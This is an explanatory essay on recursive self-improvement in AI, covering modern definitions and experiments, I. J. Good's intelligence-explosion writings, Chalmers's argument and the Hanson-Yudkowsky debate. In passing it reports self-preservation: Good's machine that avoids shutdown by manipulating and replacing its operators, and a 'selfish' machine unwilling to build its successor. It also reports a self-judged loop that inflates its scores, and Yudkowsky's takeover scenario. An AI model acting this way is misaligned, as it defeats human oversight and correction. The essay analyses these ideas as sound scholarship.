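# Recursive self-improvement in AI, from I. J. Good's intelligence explosion to language models that refine their own work

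## What makes self-improvement recursive

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could improve AI systems, including itself, and that each improvement would make the next one easier. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in the 1960s, when he argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" now also describes working software. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, searched the preprint server arXiv for the phrase and its close variants and found 173 papers up to 17 October 2026, 106 of them since 1 September.

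People use "recursive self-improvement" to describe both a program that edits its own instructions and a machine that builds its own replacement without human help. Evidence of the first, more modest ability is easy to mistake for evidence of the second, so the term should be used carefully.

### Models, scaffolds and evaluators

Most of the recent work uses language models, which are programs that take in text and calculate how likely each possible next fragment is. The model picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats, and can produce an answer, a proof or a computer program this way. The calculation uses the model's weights, the numbers inside its neural network. A large model has billions of them. To set the weights, a training program compares the model's predictions with real text, or scores its answers to problems, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the model does better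 next time.

Ordinary use of a language model does not change its weights. If someone corrects a chatbot and then starts a new conversation, the correction is lost unless another part of the product stored it. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, changes from one use to the next. It can include a question, instructions, documents or the model's own earlier attempts, and a different prompt can produce a very different answer from the same weights.

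To turn a model into an agent, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, which many authors call a harness. It consists of the prompts, tools, memory and code that let the model open files, run programs, read error messages and try again. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) stress that both people and the agent itself can inspect and edit a scaffold from outside. Weights can't be inspected and edited this way, and the usual way to change them is more training, which takes data, computing power and a good deal of infrastructure.

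Self-improvement also needs an evaluator to decide whether a change was for the better. The evaluator may be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, another model acting as judge, or a person. Chen, Wang and Qu define self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or its own output, where some evaluator determines what "better" means. A loop with a poor evaluator can therefore improve for a long time by its own measure without making real progress.

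### An output, a system, a process

Suppose a coding agent's first patch for a bug fails the tests. The agent reads the error message and writes a second patch, which passes. Its output has improved, but it will start on the next bug with the same abilities as before.

Now suppose the agent adds a line to its permanent instructions, telling it to check for the mistake it made. The system has improved, because later tasks benefit, but the routine that led it to write that line hasn't changed. If the agent then rewrites that routine so that it picks better lessons from its failures and throws out bad ones sooner, the process of improvement has itself improved.

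Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a roadmap of the field from November, put this in a formula:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is the thing being revised, k is the version number, Φ is the feedback, and I is the improver, meaning whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies the changes. In most loops, X changes each round while I stays as its designers made it. The loop is recursive when it also changes I, so that round k + 1 uses a different improver from round k.

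*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improver can be a mixture of people, agents and automatic tests rather than a single program editing its own code, so long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a structural rather than philosophical sense, to mean that the process acts on itself. A company whose models help its researchers train better models could therefore qualify.

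### Three definitions and a program that divides them

The most demanding current definition comes from *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define recursive self-improvement as an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that AI has not reached this point and that it is not inevitable. Clark also uses the term more loosely. That same month, he distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI labs speeds up and the speed-up compounds (quoted in Cunningham's 2026 *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a dated list of quotations from Good onwards).

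In July 2026, Chen, Wang and Qu distinguished two kinds of self-improvement by their evaluators. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. It tends to converge, and outsiders can measure it. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. It has no fixed external reference and could in principle develop in any direction. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers concern bounded self-refinement.

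Liu and colleagues call self-improvement recursive when it extends to the mechanism that produces later improvements. They arrange the field into seven milestones, which start with refining single outputs, continue through training models and revising scaffolds, and end with recursive self-improvement. Their definition requires no minimum level of autonomy and allows the evaluator to stay fixed.

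People disagree about whether STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, counts as recursive self-improvement. It starts with a short program called the improver, which takes another program and a scoring function as input. The improver uses a language model to find a version of that program that scores higher. It then receives its own code as the program to improve, but the language model's weights never change. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose over the iterations with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models.

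| Definition | What it turns on | Does STOP count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The system designs and develops its successor without people | No. GPT-4 is the same model at the end, and people built it |
| Chen, Wang and Qu | No fixed evaluator outside the loop | No. The scoring function stays fixed |
| Liu and colleagues | The mechanism of improvement is itself under revision | Yes. The improver rewrites the improver |

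Everyday usage is looser than all three. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) reports that people working on software agents now apply the term to loops that improve an external artifact while the model stays frozen. One of its examples is AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the scaffold of an inner research agent. Liu and colleagues observe that the outer agent stayed fixed throughout the main run, so by their definition the run improved only the inner agent, not the improver.

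The roadmap's definition is the most useful of the three for sorting evidence because it isolates the recursion. Anthropic's mixes recursion with autonomy, so a model that built its successor unaided would qualify even if its method never improved. Chen, Wang and Qu's mixes recursion with the loss of a fixed standard, so a program that kept getting better at improving programs, as judged by sound and unchanging tests, would never qualify. But the roadmap's definition doesn't require the changes to help, and an agent that can edit its improver can also make it worse, as STOP did with the weaker models. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds a performance test. The older version must have contributed to making the newer one, and the newer one must then achieve a comparable further improvement with strictly less work, or a greater improvement with the same amount of work.

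### Four questions to ask of any loop

The field has no agreed standard for what counts as recursive self-improvement. As a reading aid, the following questions combine the concerns behind these definitions. They apply equally well to a chatbot, a self-editing program or a research laboratory.

1. Does the gain persist after the task?
2. Does it reach the improver?
3. Do gains hold up or grow over successive rounds?
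4. Where does the evaluator's information come from?

Persistence is the easiest to check. Chen, Wang and Qu order methods by how long their changes last. A refined answer is lost when the episode ends, an update to the weights made during use may last for a session, and changes to a scaffold can accumulate indefinitely. Liu and colleagues note that a corrected patch may stay in a code base for years, but it improves the agent that wrote it only if the correction also changed something the agent will reuse.

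*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines self-improvement as recursive when a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. A robotics experiment shows how a loop can look recursive without meeting this criterion. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) ran 123 rounds in which agents proposed new skills for a robot and automatic checks accepted or rejected them. People made 113 repairs to the surrounding scaffold, about twice the number of the agents' accepted changes to the skill library. The agents improved the robot, but only humans improved the scaffold, although the agents had first diagnosed several of the faults that people repaired.

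Even when a loop revises its improver, few researchers test whether the revision helped. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a direct way to check, the swap test, which gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and budget and compares what each produces. They examined 26 studies that claim a better improver and found such a comparison in four.

An evaluator's information may not come from where the evaluator is located, so its source has to be traced. A model that runs its code gets new information from the computer, while one that rereads its answer and judges it correct adds nothing from outside. Tests that the model wrote itself fall somewhere between, since the computer does run them but what they check for may reflect the model's own misunderstanding. Chen, Wang and Qu rank the sources from most to least reliable as formal proof checkers, tests and other feedback from running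 code, learned judges, and a model's own confidence. In their reading of the literature, demonstrated self-improvement is stronger when the source is more reliable, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

A weak source of feedback can spoil a self-improvement loop without any visible sign. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment by Chenyu Zhou in which a model trained against its own judge. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy against hidden correct answers stayed at 0.20.

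### Three invented series

The figures in this table are all invented to illustrate the question about successive rounds. Three agents each complete 100 tasks a day at the start, then go through five rounds of improvement.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking gains | 100 | 180 | 220 | 240 | 250 | 255 |
| Constant gains | 100 | 131 | 162 | 193 | 224 | 255 |
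| Growing gains | 100 | 105 | 115 | 135 | 175 | 255 |

The agent with shrinking gains adds 80 tasks, then 40, 20, 10 and 5, and if the halving continues it will never pass 260. The agent with constant gains adds 31 every round. The agent with growing gains adds 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. All three start at 100 and finish at 255, so the first and last scores alone are not enough to distinguish them, and after round three the agent with growing gains is in last place. Five more rounds on the same patterns would take the agents to just under 260, to 410 and to 5,215. Only the growing series resembles what Good had in mind, and five rounds do not guarantee that its pattern will continue.

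Whether gains appear to grow also depends on the unit. Measured as a percentage, the constant gain of 31 tasks falls from 31% in the first round to about 14% in the last. If each round of the growing series uses twice as much computing power as the round before, the gain per unit of computing power does not grow. Conversely, constant gains would look like acceleration over time if each round were shorter than the last.

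In published results, successive gains from self-improvement often shrink. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that ECG-RSI, a system for interpreting electrocardiograms, gained 13.07, then 3.01, then 0.38 points on seven outside benchmarks.

The gains on such a curve are not a reliable measure of how good the improver is. They can shrink even as the improver gets better, because the system has little room left to improve. They can also grow when an unchanged improver reaches a stage where progress is easy. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems that both score zero, where any improver will add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If an early improver works on the first system and a later improver works on the second, the later one looks eight times as good even though the two improvers are equal.

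MetaRSI, a 2026 system, revises the policies by which it improves itself. Liu and colleagues compared its revised improver with an unrevised one, giving both the same starting system and matched budgets. The revised improver gained 7.2 points in the second stretch of improvement and 26.2 over five stretches, while the unrevised one gained 4.9 and 20.7. But the gain per stretch declined for both. The budgets exclude the resources used to revise the improver, which the researchers counted separately.

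## Good's argument in his own texts, 1959 to 1966

Good's passage on the intelligence explosion is a few sentences in a 58-page paper that is mostly about how brains store memories and meanings. People usually quote the passage alone, but Good had been working towards it since 1951, and his earlier versions set a lower threshold for the explosion. He also published several doubts about the idea.

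Irving John Good was a statistician with unusually early experience of computers. He was born in London in 1916, took a doctorate at Cambridge, and spent much of the Second World War breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park. According to Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, he was the main statistician in teams under Alan Turing and others, and early electronic computers did part of the work. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from film-maker James Barrat's book on AI, reports that Good and Turing also talked about intelligent machines. After the war Good taught briefly at Manchester, made a few suggestions for the university's computer project, and returned to secret government work.

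### From a book review to an "explosion"

The earliest text Good later cited for the idea is his review of D. R. Hartree's book on calculating machines. In *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) remarked that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could do its own programming. He did not develop the idea further, because such speculation would not have suited the matter-of-fact style of Hartree's book.

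Others had come close to Good's argument by then. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by the blogger lukeprog (2012), starts with Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world". In 1949 John von Neumann argued that automata below a critical size can build only automata simpler than themselves, but that above it each could build a more complex one, and the process could become "explosive". Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and take control. Von Neumann was writing about complexity, though, and Turing's prediction, as lukeprog quotes it, doesn't depend on machines designing machines. Good combined the two ideas, arguing that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines.

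Good described the explosion in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959). It was mainly about the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was trying to train to tell shapes apart. On the last page, Good argued that once people have a machine that is "good enough", perhaps at a cost of $100 million, they can set it to work designing a better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought this could end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

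Good also expected the change to be sudden. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Earlier in the lecture, Good distinguished between a procedure and the method for improving it, which is central to what makes self-improvement recursive. By his definition, an organisation learns if it changes its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method for making those changes is also a procedure, of "type II", and the organisation can learn to improve that too. Liu and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2026 between the thing being revised and the improver. Good used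 his distinction to speculate about the layers of the brain's cortex and did not mention it again when he discussed the intelligence explosion.

Good also noticed the problem of the evaluator. A machine that could tell when it had found a better way to classify its experiences could reward itself without a teacher, but it would need some way to judge which classification was better. Statisticians could already measure how well data points separated into clusters. Good had no such measure for more general cases, and suggested that the machine should favour simple hypotheses.

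Good returned to the subject in 1962 with *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology he edited. He thought the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a human baby might cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one. In this version, the explosion is in science. Good defined "explosive" in a note as far faster than any science had developed before, and he expected medicine, for example, to make giant strides every month.

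### One paper with two dates

Good next gave two talks, one at a conference at the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962 and the other at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. He based *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) on these talks. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964, and the paper appeared in volume 6 of the book series *Advances in Computers*.

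The 2005 reprint from Good's university gives the copyright date of *Advances in Computers, Volume 6* as 1965, and the computer science bibliography dblp also lists the volume under 1965. The publisher Elsevier's electronic edition dates it to 1966, and many citations follow that edition. Both dates refer to the same text, which Good finished before 1965.

### The argument, step by step

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers treats Good's 1965 passage as the basic argument for an intelligence explosion. The passage is very short, and the full argument requires several premises that Good did not state.

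1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. (Stated, as a definition.)
2. Designing machines is one of those activities. (Stated.)
3. Designs better than the machine's own remain to be found, and the machine can find them. (Unstated.)
4. Someone builds the better machine, which can then repeat the step, as can its successors. (Unstated.)
5. Each round is quick enough, and gains enough, for the whole series to count as an explosion. (Unstated.)
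6. So machine intelligence explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind. (Stated, as something that would "unquestionably" follow.)

The first two premises show only that the machine is a better designer than any person, not that it can design a machine better than itself. One could argue that it can because people designed the first machine, and a better designer should be able to improve on their work. That is plausible if the first machine fell well short of the best possible design. If it was already close, even a far better designer could improve it only slightly.

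Good had reasons to think that machines could go well beyond the human level. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that at double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. He offered no calculation for this figure. He gave a better reason in a note to the 1962 essay, which suggests two limits on human brains that do not apply to machines. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise, and the human head may be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy.

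Good expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons. He added that machines could communicate directly, while human committees have to rely on speech. These are reasons to expect fast thinking, but a new machine also has to be built and tested. If each generation took ten years, five generations would take fifty. For the first machine, Good wrote that the right design would come from successive approximation, and that the amount of experimentation might be prohibitive without advances in theory. He did not explain why later machines would need less experimentation. A later section covers growth models that quantify this part of the argument.

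Good's 1965 definition also requires more than his argument needs. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the process, even if it was bad at other things. In 1958 he had required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one. Because the 1965 definition requires superiority at everything, it includes machine design, but an explosion could begin before any machine met it.

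In Good's argument, the machine is both the improver and the thing being improved, in the terms of the previous section's formula. A gain reaches the improver automatically, because a more intelligent machine is also a better designer. For most of the loops described in that section, one has to check whether a gain reaches the improver.

### Four doubts from 1962

The most direct challenge to the third premise is in Good's own 1962 essay, where he admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. People would then have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, and that translated languages and wrote music and poetry very quickly but without much inspiration. The main hope for explosive progress would be specially bred men and women, who might eventually find a way through the ceiling. But Good thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed.

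He also wondered whether a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", much as a company or a country can be too large. He suggested that this would explain why genius is allied to madness and why people are not much more intelligent than they are, though he preferred other explanations, including that geniuses and madmen are often maltreated when young. The doubt matters more to his argument than its place in a footnote suggests, because he expected machines to improve partly by getting bigger.

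In 1962 Good suggested that a selfish machine, which might refuse to design its own replacement, could improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He repeated the point in the later paper, where he attributed the reluctant machine to a science fiction story in which it did not want to be put out of a job. It could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition", he wrote, by acquiring new equipment. This avoids the machine's fear of being replaced, but assumes it would be content to become unrecognisable.

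The last doubt is in a bracketed note at the end of the essay, signed "A. Ed.", apparently by one of Good's fellow editors. The editor wrote that certain scientific problems might be hard enough to hold up even an excellent artificial intelligence for a very long time, and gave the example of psychical research, where many of the best scientists had worked for decades without decisive results. The example is weak, because a field can also stall when there is nothing to find. The general point is still the most serious of the four, since it doesn't require a ceiling on machine intelligence. Even if better designs existed and each machine could find the next, there would be no explosion if finding them took a very long time.

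### The rest of the 1965 paper

The paper begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good gave little support for this. He wrote that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and might solve problems created by "microbes and men" as well as the social problems it would itself create. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion or more to the world, so Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He added that the sign of this value was uncertain, because the machine might make the human race redundant.

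Most of what follows is a theory of the brain, which Good thought people would need to understand better before they could build the machine. He started from the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that are active together for about half a second. Good added the idea of subassemblies, smaller groups within an assembly that he suggested stay active after it breaks up, typically for about ten seconds, and help determine which assembly comes next.

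Good's example was the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. A digit can't trigger the next one by itself, because a 6 is followed by different digits in different places. But suppose the assembly for each digit leaves behind several subassemblies that die out one after another. Those still active then show which digits came up recently and how long ago. After 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 they form a pattern unique to that sequence, and the pattern triggers the assembly for 5. This works as long as no run of six digits occurs twice in the stretch Aitken had memorised.

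Good also explained meaning in terms of subassemblies. The meaning of a statement, for a particular listener, lies in the subassemblies it leaves active, and two statements mean nearly the same thing if they leave similar sets active. He argued that storing meanings instead of wordings would save a great deal of space. If every proposition could be worded in a hundred ways, a brain that stored meanings would need a hundredth of the room. For associations between pairs of propositions, the saving would be a factor of 10,000. He concluded that the machine would also have to handle meanings, but that its designers would not have to solve every problem of semantics first, because an artificial neural network could learn meanings through reward and punishment, much as a child does.

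He therefore expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once in a very large artificial neural network, alongside an ordinary computer. Training would strengthen or weaken the connections in small steps. He thought that money and complexity could make up for a lack of ingenuity, so that a carelessly designed machine with 10¹³ components might do as well as a well-designed one with 10⁹. Much of this is recognisable in today's language models, but not his proposal to connect the artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters and receivers.

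Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on his theory of the brain. He offered the theory as a guide to building the first ultraintelligent machine, and wrote that such machines would design all the later ones, on principles he could not guess.

### How the forecasts fared

In the 1958 lecture, Good thought it more likely than not that a really useful artificial brain would come within a century. If it did, he guessed that it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1988. In the 1962 essay he named 1978, "for what it is worth", as the year in which "all this" would come to pass. In the later paper he was more cautious and wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century.

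Nobody had built one by 1978 or by the end of the century. Good was also too optimistic about hardware. He was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, a speed commercial processors reached around 2000.

Good's argument is about what would happen once the machine existed, so the missed dates don't refute it. But the lecture's claim about a critical size can be compared with what has happened since. Good expected machines to be of little use until shortly before the explosion. Instead, they have become useful gradually, over decades, and some now do things he listed in 1962 as benefits we could still get if machine intelligence had a ceiling, such as translating languages and writing poetry. This counts against a sudden threshold, though an explosion could still follow a long period of useful progress. By his own reasoning, the longer transition is welcome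 because it gives people more time to adapt.

### Docility, and a change of mind

The most famous sentence in the paper is often quoted without its final condition. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The explosion could happen without this docility, but people could not then safely leave the inventing to machines. Good did not explain how to make the machine docile, and relying on its advice is somewhat circular, because people would need to trust the machine before they could trust what it told them about controlling it.

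In a 1970 text that lukeprog quotes, Good argued that people could not count on switching an ultraintelligent machine off, because it could recommend who its operators should be, arrange for them to be well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the implications, and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. In 1982 he considered the option of building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems that stood in the way of designing an ethical one.

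Barrat describes Good's later change of view as a U-turn. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death in 2009. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, on human survival, and wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

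Barrat had previously counted Good among the optimists, and this view was darker than the paper's opening. The change was smaller than it looks, since Good had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1958. Pendleton remembered that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but in the passage Barrat quotes, Good still expected the machines to take over and had changed his mind only about how the explosion would end.

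## Philosophical arguments for and against an explosion

Good assumed that each machine could design a better one. Most of the philosophical debate since has been about this assumption, which Chalmers first stated precisely in 2010.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. An "AI++" is a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument for an explosion has three premises.

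1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ unless there is a defeater, his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The brain also appears to be a machine, which people could eventually emulate by closely simulating its internal processes. Critics objected that evolution might have needed extraordinary luck, and in a 2012 reply he relied mainly on the emulation argument.

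The second premise depends on "extendible" methods, meaning methods that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Almost every program and learning algorithm has room for improvement. But emulation isn't clearly extendible, since a more faithful copy of a brain is not a more intelligent brain. Emulation therefore does little to support the second premise, although it is the best support for the first. Chalmers answers that emulated brains, running on fast hardware, would help people find an extendible method.

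The case for the third premise rests on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If this is true and people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can design a system 10% more intelligent than the best that people could design, and so at least 10% more intelligent than itself. The next machine can do the same. If G₀ is human intelligence and δ is the ratio of the first machine's intelligence to ours, generation n has an intelligence of at least δⁿ × G₀. With δ at 1.1, the 49th generation would be more than 100 times as intelligent as people.

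These figures require a scale on which one system can meaningfully be 10% more intelligent than another. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one, where each machine would be only a fixed step above the last. He also offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence and instead requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about and that rises with it, such as scientific reasoning. This version avoids disputes over whether general intelligence exists, but it still needs evidence that the second ability rises with the first. Chalmers finds that more plausible for scientific ability than for the ability to be happy.

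### If the proportionality thesis fails

Chalmers considered a case where a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even an endless series of such machines would never get more than about 21% above its starting level. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument covers only series in which every step is at least as large as a fixed minimum. This answers the formal objection, but not whether machines can keep taking such steps, which is what the proportionality thesis is about. Chalmers wrote that his arguments may turn largely on the thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

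Gains can also shrink without intelligence reaching a limit. If the first gain were 10%, and the next ones were a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, intelligence would grow forever and would take more than 600 generations to double. But the thesis could eventually fail without preventing an explosion, because it only has to hold until the machines reach AI++. If the thesis fails, the conclusion no longer follows, but it could still be true, depending on how quickly the gains shrink and how many generations it would take to reach AI++.

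Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is his claim that a relatively small difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two good objections. First, Turing worked at the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so the example is weak evidence about whether large gains would continue. Second, Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, and it is not obvious that the computers he designed could design anything.

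A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parody of Good's argument. A "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would accept this conclusion, so Good's form of argument cannot be enough by itself. Chalmers suggests that the teaching explosion might fail because a pupil's brain has limited capacity. Defenders of Good's argument can reply that machines can be given more hardware, but that claim is not part of Good's reasoning. J. S. Hall similarly argues that even if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, it doesn't follow that they or the machine can improve without limit.

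Chalmers argues that even if machines turn out to be close to the limits of intelligence, they could still be very fast and very numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thinks it would be close to AI++. This argument is strongest for problems that need no slow experiments.

Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of resources. Others are motives, since people might choose not to build AI+, or AI+ might choose not to build a successor. Chalmers considers motives the most likely obstacle but is not confident that they would be enough. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might prevent AI+, they thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

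### Seed AI and returns on cognitive work

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" comes from the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he says he coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, and he gave the idea its own section in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Cunningham traces "recursive self-improvement" to a book chapter Yudkowsky published in 2007, which describes a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky wrote the chapter before the book was published, and Heusser (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, dates what may be the first use of the phrase to around 2002.

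A seed AI is meant to work on itself from early on, whereas Good's first machine already surpasses people at every intellectual task. But Yudkowsky expected true recursive self-improvement only after the system had acquired considerable general intelligence. He contrasted this process with human culture, which accelerates because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, while the brains that do the learning stay much the same. A seed AI would also change the system that does the learning.

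Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned the debate into one about returns on "cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses the results of its intellectual work to get faster hardware or better algorithms, which then do more intellectual work, and the question is how much extra work each round makes possible. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. He calls this average k and describes three possible futures for AI.

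If k is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, and improving AI might be one of them. If returns were logarithmic, an AI that invested 1,000 units of work in improving itself would gain about 6.908 units, and reinvesting those would raise the gain only to 6.915. Millions of machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one such machine.

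If k is slightly above one, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy, while a k well above one produces an explosion. Yudkowsky's main evidence for the explosion is human evolution. Our ancestors' brains improved greatly without needing exponentially more evolutionary pressure for each improvement. Human beings have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could make equivalent improvements to itself.

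The second point is a real difference between AI and earlier technologies. The evidence from evolution is weaker, and Yudkowsky calls his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified". Like the Turing example, it covers only part of the curve. It suggests that progress did not get exponentially harder up to human intelligence, but it doesn't show what happens beyond that level.

By 2017 Yudkowsky regarded recursive self-improvement as only one part of a broader question about how ability grows with resources and further optimisation. He pointed to AI's very fast progress at the board game Go, which had not involved anything he would call a seed AI.

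### One system or a whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether AI systems would improve themselves very quickly. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected progress to come from many specialised systems and firms that trade improvements with one another. Yudkowsky thought a single system could pull far ahead of everyone else.

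Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve each other. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work. He argued that no more than three such bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's real-life example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet the team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small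 ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs would be an exception.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the leading competitor gets ahead. The gap grows if early wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if information leaks, or if firms share standards and buy from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He used this, along with the way advantages accumulate, to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not, since Engelbart's tools helped his engineers without changing their brains.

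Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that AI could bring rapid change but disagreed about how it would happen. In an article the same year, quoted by Cunningham, Hanson wrote that the world economy might come to double every week to month instead of every 15 years. He expected this growth to be spread across the economy. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the first AI with sustained returns from self-improvement rewrites its own software, or buys or steals much more hardware. It learns to predict protein structures, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular machines.

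Experience with language models has favoured Hanson on how improvements spread. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a training method that rewards a model for answers a program can check. The method accounts for many recent gains in coding and mathematics, and in early 2025 it appeared in several systems rather than giving one company a lasting lead. Protein structure prediction also departed from Yudkowsky's scenario. In 2020 AlphaFold, a specialised system designed by Google DeepMind researchers, largely solved the problem without first improving itself.

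Other developments fit Yudkowsky's side better. A single language model can now write software, translate and solve mathematical problems, which one would not expect from Hanson's picture of many specialised systems. Companies also keep some improvements to themselves, as UberTool planned to. Salvaggio reports that when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence because it might help other companies.

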